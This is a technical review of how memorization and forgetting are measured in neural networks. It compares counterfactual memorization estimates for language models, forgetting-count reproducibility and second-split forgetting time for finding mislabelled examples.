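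The method assumes that training on a batch has no effect before it happens, and that without that training, the model's performance on the batch and on the held-out text would have improved by the same amount on average. The second assumption is weaker than requiring both groups to be random draws from one source. It could hold even if the developers removed duplicates from the training data but not from the held-out text.

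The estimate applies only to a group of texts, because nobody can observe how one document's likelihood would have changed without training on it. The comparison with held-out text is credible only when averaged over many documents. In practice, the groups are also large. Lesci and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of eight language models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, whose training data and checkpoints are public. The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the researchers treated the roughly one million sequences used between checkpoints as a single group and sampled 100 of them to represent it. If the model had very strongly memorized one sequence in ten thousand, the estimate would almost certainly miss it.

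Four results stand out:

- Every group showed some memorization at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it. It was stronger early in training and followed the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update.
- The effect on a group then declined, and levelled off after about 25,000 steps. It was stronger and lasted longer in larger models, and in the smallest model nothing persisted.
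- At the end of the first epoch, many groups had no statistically significant memorization left, and the most recent groups had the most. Lesci and colleagues suspect that large updates early in training overwrite what the model has just learned, while the small updates near the end leave it in place.
- The pattern in the 12-billion-weight model was predictable from much smaller ones, such as the model with 410 million weights.

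Lesci and colleagues also say their method answers a different question from Feldman and Zhang's, whose score describes a training procedure rather than one trained model. A company that wants to know what its released model has memorized needs to know about the actual run, including the order in which the model read the data. Lesci and colleagues' method describes that run, but unlike the subset method, it can't identify individual memorized documents.

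### Random insertions

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained a set of models for research on memorization, with comparison groups assigned at random. They prepared book passages, invented biographies, test questions and other texts, and randomly chose how many times each would appear in the training data, from 0 to 256. They first removed any training documents that already matched these texts, then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The texts they never inserted serve as the held-out group, so a single trained model is enough to estimate the average effect of one copy, or of 16, on each type of text.

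The 8-billion-weight model memorized texts more weakly when Wei and colleagues mixed the same insertions into 500 billion tokens than into 100 billion. When they inserted the texts only during the first quarter of a 1-billion-weight model's training, the finished model had not memorized them. Inserting the texts only during the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading the insertions throughout training. This agrees with Lesci and colleagues' finding about recent groups. Hayes and colleagues also found that texts appearing late in training are easier to identify as training data.

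In the Hubble models, extra copies of a text increase its measured memorization, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' experiment near-duplicates reduce the score. These results are compatible because the comparisons differ. Wei and colleagues measure the combined effect of 16 copies by comparing a text that appears 16 times with texts that do not appear at all. Zhang and colleagues measure how much one copy adds to the rest by leaving it out while random sampling determines which other copies are in the training data.

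### One pair of models

Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, kept the comparison between IN and OUT models but reduced it to two models. They split a dataset at random into two halves and train one model on each half with identical settings. Every text is then in the training data of exactly one model, so the pair provides a score for the whole dataset. The score, which they call the target reference advantage, is the average over the chosen tokens of

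log(probability from the model that trained on the text) − log(probability from the other model).

Patterns that occur in both halves raise both probabilities, so their effects cancel, leaving only the effect of patterns found in one half. The average can cover an entire document or only a sensitive part, such as a telephone number.

The estimate is unbiased, so its average over all possible splits and random seeds equals the counterfactual score for models trained on random halves, with log-probability as the performance measure. The estimate's average over the training texts has the same expected value as the generalization gap, here the test loss minus the training loss.

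For any single text, however, the estimate from one pair is noisy because it depends on which related texts landed in which half and on the two runs' starting weights and data order. If a text's log-probability varies between training runs with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two models' log-probabilities has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, or about 1.41σ. With 100 IN models and 300 OUT models, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation would be √(1/100 + 1/300) × σ, or about 0.12σ, roughly a twelfth as large. Matching that precision would take 150 pairs.

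A single pair is more useful for averages over many texts, which is how Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use it. They fine-tuned language models on student essays, invented job applications and medical cases, and measured memorization of the private details. Memorization kept rising after validation loss reached its minimum, until training had lasted about ten times as long. It was also stronger with higher learning rates and smaller training sets.

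In one experiment, researchers trained a model on 2,000 examples, 20 of which were job applications whose answers were random four-digit numbers. The model could learn these answers only by memorizing them, and it memorized them far more strongly than when it trained on the 20 applications alone. On their own, the random numbers gave the model nothing to generalize, so validation loss was lowest after one epoch and training stopped there. In the mixture, the ordinary examples kept lowering validation loss for several more epochs, and the model saw the random numbers again in each one. In this experiment, how much the model memorized about rare examples depended on how long the common ones took to learn.

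### Estimates without an OUT model

Other shortcuts replace the OUT models with a calculation. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one that uses the model's loss on unseen strings of similar frequency to estimate the loss it would have had on a training string without training on it. The paper's stricter measure, contextual memorization, uses the lowest test loss instead. In the paper's experiments, the training strings come from a language with a known probability distribution. For ordinary text, researchers would first have to decide which unseen strings count as similar.

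Tiwari and colleagues instead use the finished model to compare the probability of a suffix after its own prefix with its average probability after thousands of random prefixes from the training data. They class a sequence as memorized only if the first probability is high enough for the model to reproduce the text and many times larger than the second. In the largest Llama and OPT models they tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that counted as memorized under the simple reproduction test failed this stricter one. Even in a set of sequences that each appeared only once in the training data, about 40% failed.

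To check the ratio against the counterfactual score, Tiwari and colleagues picked 50 sequences from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and for each one retrained a model with 124 million weights, leaving that sequence out. The ratio and the score had a Pearson correlation of 0.71 and a Spearman correlation of 0.65. They therefore recommend their measure for ranking sequences, not as a replacement for the score.

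The ratio can also be large when the model could have learned from many documents that the suffix follows the prefix, because it discounts only suffixes that are common after any prefix. For example, "Oslo" is very likely after "The capital of Norway is" and very unlikely after a random prefix, so the ratio is large. But a model that had never trained on a given document containing this sentence would almost certainly still complete it correctly, so the document's counterfactual score would be close to 0.

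## How reproducible are the scores, and do they rank examples alike?

A forgetting count comes from one training run, so chance affects it. If a photograph's count changed completely with the random seed, it would describe the run rather than the photograph, and it would be no use for deciding which data to keep. The counterfactual memorization score is already an average over many runs, but a second batch of runs might give a different average. Either score might also depend on the network's architecture (its design). Even if both scores were perfectly reproducible, they could still rank the examples differently.

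### Repeating the count with a new seed

Toneva and colleagues counted forgetting events on CIFAR-10 with ten seeds. The counts from two seeds had an average Pearson correlation of 0.892, which compares the counts themselves rather than their ranks as Spearman correlation does. They also split the ten runs at random into two sets of five and added up each example's events within each set. The correlation between the two sets of totals was 0.976.

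The higher figure is what one would predict from the lower one. Suppose that each count is the sum of a fixed part, which belongs to the example, and independent noise, which belongs to the run. Averaging *k* runs should then raise a correlation of *r* to

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

which statisticians call the Spearman–Brown formula. With *r* = 0.892 and *k* = 5, this gives 4.46/4.568 = 0.976. On this model, about 89% of the variation in a single run's counts comes from differences between examples and about 11% from the run.

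Toneva and colleagues also trained with 100 seeds and averaged the runs in 20 groups of five. The 95% confidence intervals were narrow for the least forgotten examples, so a low forgetting count is the method's most dependable result.

The ranking also settles well before training ends. Toneva and colleagues compared the ranking after various numbers of epochs with the final one after 200. The ranking after 25 epochs already correlated well with the final one. By epoch 75 it was very stable, and they could identify the unforgettable examples and the 17,000 most forgotten ones with high accuracy.

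The final count includes every event from the first 75 epochs, which accounts for some of this stability. The training schedule also divided the step size by five at epoch 60, which probably made later forgetting rarer. Because the test compares two moments in the same run, it supports stopping the count early but does not provide evidence that another run would give the same ranking.

### Why a high correlation leaves individual ranks unreliable

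In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (2024), Kwok, Anand and colleagues trained a ResNet-20, a small image network, 40 times on CIFAR-10 and computed eight difficulty scores in each run, including the forgetting count. Most of the scores varied more from run to run for harder examples than for easy ones.

They then averaged each score over five runs and compared the result with the average over another five. The median change in an example's rank was 3% to 10% of the dataset (1,500 to 5,000 places), depending on the score, and the 95% interval reached 10% to 40%. When they used each average to split the dataset into an easier and a harder half, 5% to 20% of the examples changed halves.

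These figures can hold alongside a correlation of 0.976, as a simple example shows. Suppose that 50,000 photographs have forgetting counts spread evenly from 5 to 29, with 2,000 photographs at each count. In a second run, every count goes up or down by 2 at random. The two sets of counts correlate at 0.96, because a change of 2 is small compared with the whole range. But a change of 2 moves a photograph past about 4,000 others in the ranking, or 8% of the dataset.

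The same calculation can be applied to Toneva and colleagues' correlation of 0.976 between two averages. If scores followed a bell curve, the median change in rank would be about 4% of the dataset, and about 7% of the examples would move from one half of the ranking to the other. Both numbers fall inside the ranges that Kwok and colleagues report. The match is only rough, because real forgetting counts don't follow a bell curve and the two groups used different networks. But the two papers seem to describe about the same amount of noise and to differ mainly in which statistic they emphasize.

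Kwok and colleagues explain that ranks are unstable because the noise in an example's score is large compared with the gap between its score and its neighbours' scores. Hard examples have widely spread but noisy scores, while easy examples have steadier scores, with thousands packed so closely that a tiny change reorders them. Most examples at every level of difficulty therefore have inconsistent ranks. This explanation also fits the narrow intervals for the least forgotten examples, whose counts are reliably near 0 but whose order means very little.

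Unstable rankings matter less for pruning a dataset than for judging single examples. If someone removes the least forgotten 30% of CIFAR-10, little is lost when a few thousand photographs near the cutoff swap places, because their counts are similar. Singling out one photograph as mislabelled because of its rank is riskier. Kwok and colleagues stress this danger for large models, where researchers can often do only five or ten runs. Adding runs helps slowly, because the noise in an average shrinks with the square root of their number.

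### Forgetting in fine-tuned networks

Scores from different seeds agree much less in fine-tuning. Daga and Ramu fine-tuned two networks pretrained on ImageNet, a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (DeiT-Small), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They used 2,064 retinal scans in seven diagnostic classes and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and set some of each aside for testing.

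They trained each combination with ten seeds on the same training images. They counted forgetting events and also fitted a decay constant for each image, which is larger when the network forgets the image faster. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between two runs.

| Images | Network | Forgetting count, two seeds | Decay constant, two seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | ResNet-18 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
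| Retinal scans | DeiT-Small | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Birds | ResNet-18 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Birds | DeiT-Small | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The decay constant adds little information beyond the number of forgetting events. Fewer than 1% of the images followed the steady decline on which it is based, and Daga and Ramu conclude that it mainly reflects whether the network ever forgets an image. They recommend counting forgetting events instead in future work.

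Several differences probably explain why these correlations are so far below 0.892. More than half of the images were never forgotten in these short runs, so many counts are 0 and one chance event moves an image a long way up the ranking. DeiT-Small trained for only about 20 epochs on average, compared with 200 in Toneva and colleagues' experiment. Pearson correlation also gives extra weight to the examples with the highest counts, while Spearman correlation treats all ranks alike. If the Spearman–Brown formula holds at least roughly for ranks, averaging ten runs would raise a correlation of 0.37 to about 0.85, still a little below what Toneva and colleagues got from single runs.

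The first version of Daga and Ramu's paper reported almost no reproducibility, with correlations between 0.002 and 0.137. In those runs, a new seed also changed which images were in the training set. The analysis matched images by their row in the training data, so it compared the histories of different photographs. When Daga and Ramu matched images by file path instead, the same runs gave correlations of 0.35 to 0.53. The revised paper withdraws the earlier conclusion.

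The revised paper still wrongly says that neither Toneva and colleagues nor several later groups reported what happens to a score when the run is repeated. Toneva and colleagues tested this, first with ten seeds and then with 100.

Daga and Ramu also used their scores to show a network its most easily forgotten images more often. They compared this with drawing images uniformly, balancing the classes, starting with easy images and starting with hard ones. In the most extreme setting, the most easily forgotten image was 28 times as likely to be drawn as the least easily forgotten one. None of the 48 comparisons with uniform sampling showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. The largest differences were losses. For example, starting with easy images lowered macro F1, which weights all classes equally, by 3.4 points on bird photographs.

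The test is weak because, with three seeds per method, it could detect only differences of about four accuracy points or more. It does rule out a large benefit, though. A score can be fairly stable and still not help anyone train a better network. Daga and Ramu suggest that extra practice on forgotten images helps little because a fine-tuned network usually relearns them within an epoch or two without it.

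### Repeating the counterfactual estimates

Feldman and Zhang checked how reproducible their memorization scores were by estimating them twice on CIFAR-100, each time with a fresh set of 2,000 ResNet-50 networks. At each of many thresholds, they listed the examples that scored above it in each set of runs. They measured the overlap between the two lists with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of examples on both lists divided by the number on at least one. They also averaged the differences between the two estimates for the listed examples.

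The memorization scores agreed closely. The Jaccard similarity drops only near a threshold of 1, where so few examples qualify that adding or removing a handful has a large effect, even though the estimates barely differ. This agreement is expected, because Feldman and Zhang's error bound implies a standard deviation of at most 0.049 with 2,000 networks.

Feldman and Zhang's influence estimates are less steady, because some of the 500 million pairs pass a low threshold by chance. Agreement fell clearly around a threshold of 0.1, which is one reason they chose 0.15. At 0.15, the two sets of runs selected 1,095 and 1,062 pairs. About 82% of the pairs in each list also appeared in the other, so nearly one in five depends on which networks they happened to train. The estimates themselves varied less than the lists, with an average difference below 0.015.

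In a similar check, Zhang and colleagues divided the 400 language models they had trained on one collection into separate groups of equal size, computed every document's score within each group, and compared the rankings. The rankings varied between groups of 6 models, but with groups of 96 their Spearman correlation was already levelling off near 1.

The counterfactual score looks far more reproducible than the forgetting count, but the comparison is uneven because one repeat of Feldman and Zhang's estimate uses 2,000 networks, whereas one repeat of Toneva and colleagues' count uses one. By the Spearman–Brown formula, two averages of the forgetting count, each over 100 runs, would correlate at about 0.999. Averaging can make almost any score reproducible, so reproducibility is not evidence that a score measures memorization.

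### Changing the architecture

Broad features of a forgetting ranking carry over from one architecture to another. Toneva and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 photographs with a small network that has only two convolutional layers, and found that this ranking was reasonably good at identifying the photographs that the much deeper ResNet-18 never forgets. They also used a ResNet-18's forgetting counts to choose training data for a larger network, a WideResNet. It still performed almost as well as possible with 30% of the data removed, although they trained it with a different version of gradient descent.

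Scores for individual photographs carry over less well between architectures. Kwok and colleagues trained ResNets and VGGs, an older family of image networks, in several widths and depths, with 20 runs of each variant. For many photographs, the average score differed between two architectures by more than the noise between runs could explain. Switching between the ResNet and VGG families had a larger effect than making a ResNet deeper.

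The photographs whose scores changed most were visibly harder than those whose scores changed least. For most of the difficulty scores, a simple classifier could tell a run of VGG-16 from a run of ResNet-20 without error using only the eight most sensitive photographs. With the eight least sensitive, it did no better than guessing. Kwok and colleagues conclude that most examples have scores that depend on the model. How often a ResNet forgets a photograph therefore depends partly on the model as well as on the photograph.

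Daga and Ramu similarly found that decay constants agreed less between their convolutional network and their transformer than between two runs of one architecture. The Spearman correlation between the two architectures was 0.30 on the retinal scans and 0.19 on the birds, compared with 0.37 to 0.59 for two runs of the same one. The transformer usually trained for fewer epochs, which could have lowered the agreement, but the gap remained when they cut every run to the same length. On the birds, the two networks also used different mini-batch sizes, so architecture may not be the only cause there.

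The two architectures agreed most on the most extreme cases. Daga and Ramu took the 10% of training images with the highest decay constants under each network and again measured the overlap with the Jaccard similarity. It was 0.29 for the scans and 0.14 for the birds, compared with 0.05 for random lists. When the lists covered half the images, the overlap was barely above chance.

Feldman and Zhang compared counterfactual scores from ResNet-50 with those from three other architectures (ResNet-18, Inception and DenseNet-100) on CIFAR-100, using 2,000 networks of each. The sets of memorized examples were highly similar. The estimates differed most between architectures whose test accuracies differed most.

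That pattern follows from the definition, because the average memorization score equals the generalization gap. If two architectures fit the training set equally well, the one with lower test accuracy must have a higher average score. Feldman and Zhang suggest that the scores may not be very sensitive to architecture as long as accuracy is similar. But their four architectures are all convolutional, so the experiment doesn't cover the kind of change Daga and Ramu made.

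### How far different scores agree

Researchers have proposed dozens of difficulty scores, and many of them are used to approximate others that take more computation. Kwok and colleagues compared ten on CIFAR-10, eight from their own runs and two published by other researchers. After averaging over the 40 runs, they found a Spearman correlation above 0.6 between every pair of scores.

Kwok and colleagues also used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between examples. The first combination accounted for about 85% of the variation and weighted all ten scores nearly equally. They interpret it as a common notion of difficulty. Part of the variation in the forgetting count, and in each of three other scores, is separate from this first combination. Together, these separate parts account for about another 10% of the variation.

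Kwok and colleagues split and ranked the dataset by the common component, but the results varied between sets of runs about as much as they had with the separate scores. Each score also varies independently of the common component, and combining the scores doesn't remove the noise within that component.

Kwok and colleagues argue from these correlations that a score needing little compute could replace one needing much more, such as Feldman and Zhang's. The evidence for this is thin because the ten scores they analysed do not include counterfactual memorization. They also computed their scores only on examples that the network was training on, whereas the counterfactual score depends just as much on networks that never saw the example. Kwok and colleagues suspect that an example's difficulty when it is outside the training set forms a second direction of variation among the scores.

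The counterfactual memorization score has a Spearman correlation of 0.78 with EL2N, a difficulty score that takes little compute. Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, cite this correlation as evidence that networks often need to memorize difficult examples to classify them correctly.

EL2N measures how far a network's probabilities are from the label early in training. For each class, it takes the difference between the network's probability and the ideal value, which is 1 for the example's label and 0 for the rest. The score is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If a network gives the dog labelled "cat" a probability of 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat", the score is √(0.9² + 0.9²) ≈ 1.27. A correctly labelled cat with a probability of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog" scores 0.14. The published score is an average over several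 networks.

Horoi and colleagues credit the 0.78 to *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022), which compared the rankings that ten scores produce on ImageNet. The text of that paper is less precise, reporting correlations above 0.7 among EL2N, counterfactual memorization, and DDD, a score that reflects how many networks in a group classify the image correctly. A heat map shows the correlations between all pairs of scores.

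Sorscher and colleagues emphasize "substantial diversity across metrics" and do not list the forgetting count among the scores that resemble one another. Kwok and colleagues, in contrast, found a single common component, but the two analyses used different datasets and different sets of scores. Kwok and colleagues also averaged their scores over 40 runs, which removes much of the noise that lowers correlations.

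Two rankings with a correlation of 0.78 can still disagree about many images. If they were related as jointly normal scores are, and each split ImageNet into an easier and a harder half, about a fifth of the images would land in different halves. Kwok and colleagues point out that difficulty scores correlate well even when they have no special connection, so a score needs a very high correlation with another to be a better stand-in for it than an arbitrary difficulty score.

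The differences between rankings also matter in practice. Sorscher and colleagues trained networks on the hardest images according to each score. When they kept about 80% of ImageNet, only a few scores gave the same accuracy as training on the full dataset, and counterfactual memorization was the best existing score.

The closest link between the forgetting count and the counterfactual score is the consistency score, which Jiang and colleagues define as how often networks correctly classify an example they haven't trained on. They found that simple measures of how quickly a network learns an example can reach a Spearman correlation of about 0.9 with this score. The forgetting count correlated slightly less strongly and took more epochs to reach its best correlation, partly because a network can't forget an example until it has learned it.

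The consistency score is also one of the two terms in the memorization score, since it corresponds to the OUT accuracy. Feldman and Zhang note that one minus the consistency score typically equals their memorization estimate, because networks usually fit hard-to-predict training examples by memorizing their labels. The forgetting count should therefore tend to rise with the memorization score, at least for images. The strength of this relationship is less certain, because two scores that each correlate at 0.9 with a third can have a correlation as low as 0.62 with each other.

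Feldman and Zhang write that their notion of memorization is "not directly related" to forgetting. This is true of the definitions, since one can count forgetting events without training a network that lacks the example, and compute a memorization score without checking the network before training ends. The two scores tend to pick out similar images because networks end up fitting nearly all of their training photographs, including those they forget during training. When networks leave hard examples unlearned, as Zhang and colleagues' language models did, the scores can disagree, because unlearned examples get low memorization scores.

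## Can a forgetting count tell a hard example from a rare or mislabelled one?

The forgetting count agrees fairly well with other difficulty scores, but an example can be difficult because it is rare, mislabelled or complex. Maini and colleagues object that the popular scores give similar values to examples that are difficult for these different reasons. They mainly criticise scores from a single training run, such as the forgetting count, but they extend the objection to Feldman's comparison with networks that never saw the example.

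The reason determines what to do with the example. Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, advise looking for errors and stray images to filter out, but keeping valid rare examples and perhaps collecting more like them. If a ranking puts the hairless cat and the dog labelled "cat" together at the top, deleting the top examples removes both.

### Two experiments with wrong labels

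Toneva and colleagues randomly changed the labels of 20% of CIFAR-10's training photographs and counted forgetting events. The most forgotten photographs were ones with changed labels, and none of these was unforgettable. The same photographs had far fewer forgetting events when they kept their original labels, so the wrong labels caused the difference.

*A Survey of Dataset Refinement for Problems in Computer Vision Datasets* (2022) recommends recording each example's forgetting events to find wrong labels.

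Another experiment by Toneva and colleagues showed a weakness in that rule. They added heavy random noise to the pixels of 20% of the photographs without changing the labels. The noisy photographs had much the same distribution of forgetting counts as photographs with wrong labels, so a high count can come from a noisy image as easily as from a wrong label.

Maini and colleagues changed 10% of the labels and measured how well several scores separated the wrong labels from the right ones. Their measure was the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled example scores higher than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one, counting ties as half. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

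Suppose that two mislabelled photographs have forgetting counts of 5 and 0, and three correctly labelled ones have counts of 2, 1 and 0. There are six ways to pair a mislabelled photograph with a correctly labelled one. The mislabelled photograph has the higher count in three pairs and ties in one, which counts as half, so the AUC is 3.5/6 = 0.58.

The forgetting count's AUC on CIFAR-10 was also 0.58, hardly better than guessing. It was 0.38 on MNIST and 0.30 on CIFAR-100. An AUC of 0.30 means the count ranks a correctly labelled photograph above a mislabelled one about 70% of the time. Checking CIFAR-100's labels in order from most to least forgotten would therefore have found errors more slowly than checking at random.

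The MNIST AUC of 0.377 also shows that many correctly labelled digits had forgetting events. A mislabelled digit can at worst tie with a correct digit whose count is 0, so the AUC must be at least half the share of correct digits with a count of 0. That share was therefore at most 75%, whereas 91.7% of the digits were unforgettable in all five runs of Toneva and colleagues' experiment with the original labels. The wrong labels probably disturbed the network's answers on correct digits, and the larger training steps that Maini and colleagues used may have done so too.

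### Learning a wrong label late

Maini and colleagues suggest that the count fails because a network often learns wrong labels very late, which leaves little time to forget them. Suppose that a short run checks the dog labelled "cat" eight times:

0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1

The network learns the dog's wrong label at the seventh check and still predicts it at the eighth. With no forgetting event, the dog has a count of 0 and is classed as unforgettable, which can happen to any example learned late. The clear photograph of a tabby, which the network classifies correctly from the start, also has a count of 0. The blurred cat from the earlier example has a count of 2, so a search for wrong labels based on high forgetting counts would flag the blurred cat and miss the dog.

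More training could change the ranking. If the model kept classifying the blurred cat correctly and the dog's next eight checks were 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, the dog's count would be 3, higher than the cat's.

Toneva and colleagues' rule for never-learned examples makes the ranking even more sensitive to when training stops. A dog image that the model misclassified at all eight checks would rank at the top, but it would drop to the bottom if the model got it right at only the last check.

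There is good evidence that networks learn wrong labels late, at least on simple images. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained a small network on MNIST for 200 epochs with various shares of wrong labels. When 20% of the labels were wrong, the network predicted the true class for 96% of the mislabelled digits after five epochs. It had fitted a tenth of the wrong labels by about epoch 11, half by epoch 18 and nine-tenths by epoch 44.

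Learning a wrong label late explains a low forgetting count only if training ends soon afterwards. If the network fits the label at epoch 18 of 200, the label could still be forgotten in the remaining 182 epochs.

Maini and colleagues offer their explanation as a hypothesis, and some of their other results fit it poorly. On CIFAR-10, their network learned many of the mislabelled photographs at the same time as correctly labelled ones. When they trained it with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, it learned most of both groups together. The explanation seems strongest for MNIST, where the network learned nearly all the wrong labels later than the right ones.

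### How the two set-ups differ

The two CIFAR-10 experiments differ in many ways besides the share of wrong labels:

| | Toneva and colleagues | Maini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 20% | 10% |
| Training photographs | 50,000 | 25,000, half of the training set |
| Network | ResNet-18 | ResNet-9 |
| Length of training | 200 epochs | At most 100 epochs, or until five epochs at 100% training accuracy |
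| Step size | 0.1, divided by 5 at epochs 60, 120 and 160 | Rises to 0.1 at epoch 10, then falls |
| Examples never learned | Ranked as most forgotten | No special rule given |
| Result reported | Distributions of counts | AUC |

The most plausible explanation is the length of training and the stopping rule. In Toneva and colleagues' run, the steps stay large until epoch 60, so if the network fits a wrong label at epoch 25, photographs that contradict the label continue to produce large updates for 35 more epochs. In Maini and colleagues' run, the steps start shrinking at epoch 10, and training can end five epochs after the network fits its last example.

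*Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) reports that measures based on forgetting detect wrong labels poorly early in training and improve later, because a network must fit a wrong label before it can forget it. It also reports that measures based on the loss work well early and get worse as the network fits the wrong labels.

The treatment of never-learned examples probably explains little. If Maini and colleagues' network reached 100% training accuracy, it had learned every example, so the treatment would matter only in a run that reached the 100-epoch limit first. In Toneva and colleagues' experiment, some mislabelled photographs may have been excluded from the unforgettable examples because the network never learned them, but that can't account for the high forgetting counts of the others.

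Part of the conflict comes from how the papers report their results. Toneva and colleagues describe the top of the ranking, while the AUC covers all of it, so both papers could be right about CIFAR-10. In the small calculation above, for example, the most forgotten photograph is mislabelled, yet the AUC is only 0.58. This difference in reporting can't explain an AUC below 0.5, but Toneva and colleagues didn't report an experiment with wrong labels on CIFAR-100 or MNIST.

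Neither paper changes these settings one at a time, so network size and the random alterations Toneva and colleagues made to their images may also matter. Computing the AUC after every epoch of one long run would test the main explanation directly.

### Second-split forgetting time

Maini and colleagues propose a different measure, which also uses forgetting but takes the example out of training first:

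1. Split the training set at random into two halves, A and B.
2. Train a network from random weights on A until it classifies all of A correctly.
3. Keep those weights and continue training on B alone.
4. After each epoch on B, test the network on every example in A.
5. For each example in A, record the first epoch from which the network gets it wrong at every remaining check. This is its second-split forgetting time.

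Suppose that the four invented pictures are in half A. One would expect checks something like these during eight epochs of training on B:

| Picture | Checks during training on B | Second-split forgetting time |
|---|---|---|
| Dog labelled "cat" | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Hairless cat | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 6 |
| Blurred cat | 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Never forgotten |
| Clear cat | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Never forgotten |

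Half B contains many dogs labelled "dog", and training on them pulls the network away from the wrong label. No example in B contradicts or supports the hairless cat's label, so the network gradually forgets it as the weights drift. Training on the other blurred cats in B preserves the blurred cat's label. The blurred cat's single lapse at epoch 3 would count as a forgetting event, but it doesn't affect the second-split forgetting time.

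Maini and colleagues first saw this order in artificial data, where the network forgot mislabelled examples quickly, forgot rare ones slowly and never forgot complex ones. They then ran a separate experiment on real images for each kind of example.

In a test of mislabelled examples, 10% of the labels in each half of CIFAR-10 were changed. The time at which the network learned an example only partly separated wrong labels from right ones. During the second training, the network quickly forgot the mislabelled examples but never forgot a large share of the correctly labelled ones.

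To test complex examples, one experiment mixed four MNIST digits with four CIFAR-10 classes and gave each digit the same label as one of the classes, so that 0 and "airplane" shared a label. It also changed 10% of the labels. The network learned many of the correctly labelled photographs as slowly as the mislabelled ones, but the time it took to forget them during the second training clearly separated the two groups. Only the learning time separated photographs from digits.

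One experiment on rare examples trained a network on CIFAR-100 with its 20 broad groups as the classes. The five original classes in each group had about 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 photographs. The network learned photographs from the smaller original classes later, but their forgetting time had little to do with class size, so it doesn't identify rare examples.

This last experiment is a weak test of truly rare examples. After the split, even the smallest classes have about 16 photographs in each half, so the second half still has examples that support their labels. Maini and colleagues first tried a dataset where people had marked how much of each object was visible, but found no strong link between the rarity of a view and how fast the network learned it. They suspect that other kinds of difficulty hid the effect.

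The two times together distinguish more kinds of example than either does alone:

| Kind of example | First training | Second training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Learned early | Not forgotten |
| Complex | Learned late | Not forgotten |
| Rare | Learned late | Forgotten slowly |
| Mislabelled | Learned late | Forgotten quickly |

### How well it finds wrong labels

Maini and colleagues compared the forgetting time with several scores from the first training alone, including the number of epochs at which the network classified the example correctly and its total confidence in the example's label over the run. The table gives the AUC for finding the changed labels.

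| Dataset | Forgetting count | Epochs correct | Total confidence | Second-split forgetting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 0.781 | 0.912 | 0.786 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.580 | 0.900 | 0.947 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.300 | 0.899 | 0.860 | 0.865 |
| MNIST | 0.377 | 0.998 | 0.965 | 0.997 |

In the paper's results, total confidence does slightly better than the forgetting time on CIFAR-10, and the number of correct epochs does better on CIFAR-100, although the paper states that the forgetting time beats the other scores on every dataset. Combining the ranks from the learning time and the forgetting time raises the AUC to 0.958 on CIFAR-10 and 0.926 on CIFAR-100.

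A single training run can therefore identify random wrong labels well. The forgetting count does this badly because it ignores how long the network was wrong before it first learned an example. The dog with the history 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 has a count of 0, like the tabby, but the network classified it correctly at only two of eight checks.

The second training has a clearer advantage for deleting examples without losing the rare ones. When Maini and colleagues removed quickly forgotten photographs from a version of CIFAR-10 with wrong labels and retrained, test accuracy rose. Removing the photographs the network learned last did little better than removing random ones. With the original labels, removing quickly forgotten photographs lowered accuracy less than random removal did, but removing late-learned ones did not. Some late-learned photographs are evidently useful, as Feldman's long-tail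 theory predicts.

The method also works on text. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT on film reviews and listed ten sentences that it had forgotten by the third epoch of the second training. All ten are mislabelled. For example, "The bottom line is the piece works brilliantly" is labelled negative.

### Why a linear model forgets in this order

Maini and colleagues prove that this order occurs in a simple case, a linear classifier with two classes. Each group of examples has features that no other group shares, plus random noise. The first half of the data contains one mislabelled example from a large group and one rare example that is alone in its group. The second half contains no mislabelled or rare examples.

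By Soudry and colleagues' theorem, if training on the second half continues forever, the classifier approaches the maximum-margin boundary for that half alone, whatever its starting weights. It then gives the mislabelled example its true class, because the rest of its group has that label. It does no better than chance on the rare example. It still classifies the complex examples correctly, because the second half contains others from their groups.

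Before that, there is a time when the classifier has very probably forgotten the mislabelled example and still remembers the rare one. Both examples start the second training with about the same margin. Every example from the mislabelled one's group pushes the classifier's prediction for it towards its true class, and these pushes add up. The rare example shares no features with the second half, so its prediction gets only random pushes, which largely cancel.

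The proof requires each input to have far more values than the square of the number of training examples. For 25,000 examples, that means far more than 625 million values, but a CIFAR-10 photograph has only 3,072. The second half in the proof also has no wrong labels, whereas a tenth of the labels in the experiments were wrong. The theorem explains the mechanism well, but the evidence that deep networks behave this way comes from the experiments.

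### Where the method fails

The second training needs a suitable step size. If the steps are too small, a large network can learn half B without forgetting anything from half A, so forgetting barely distinguishes the examples. If the steps are too large, the network may forget everything. Maini and colleagues found that step sizes like those of the first training usually work, but for CIFAR-100 they reduced them to a tenth.

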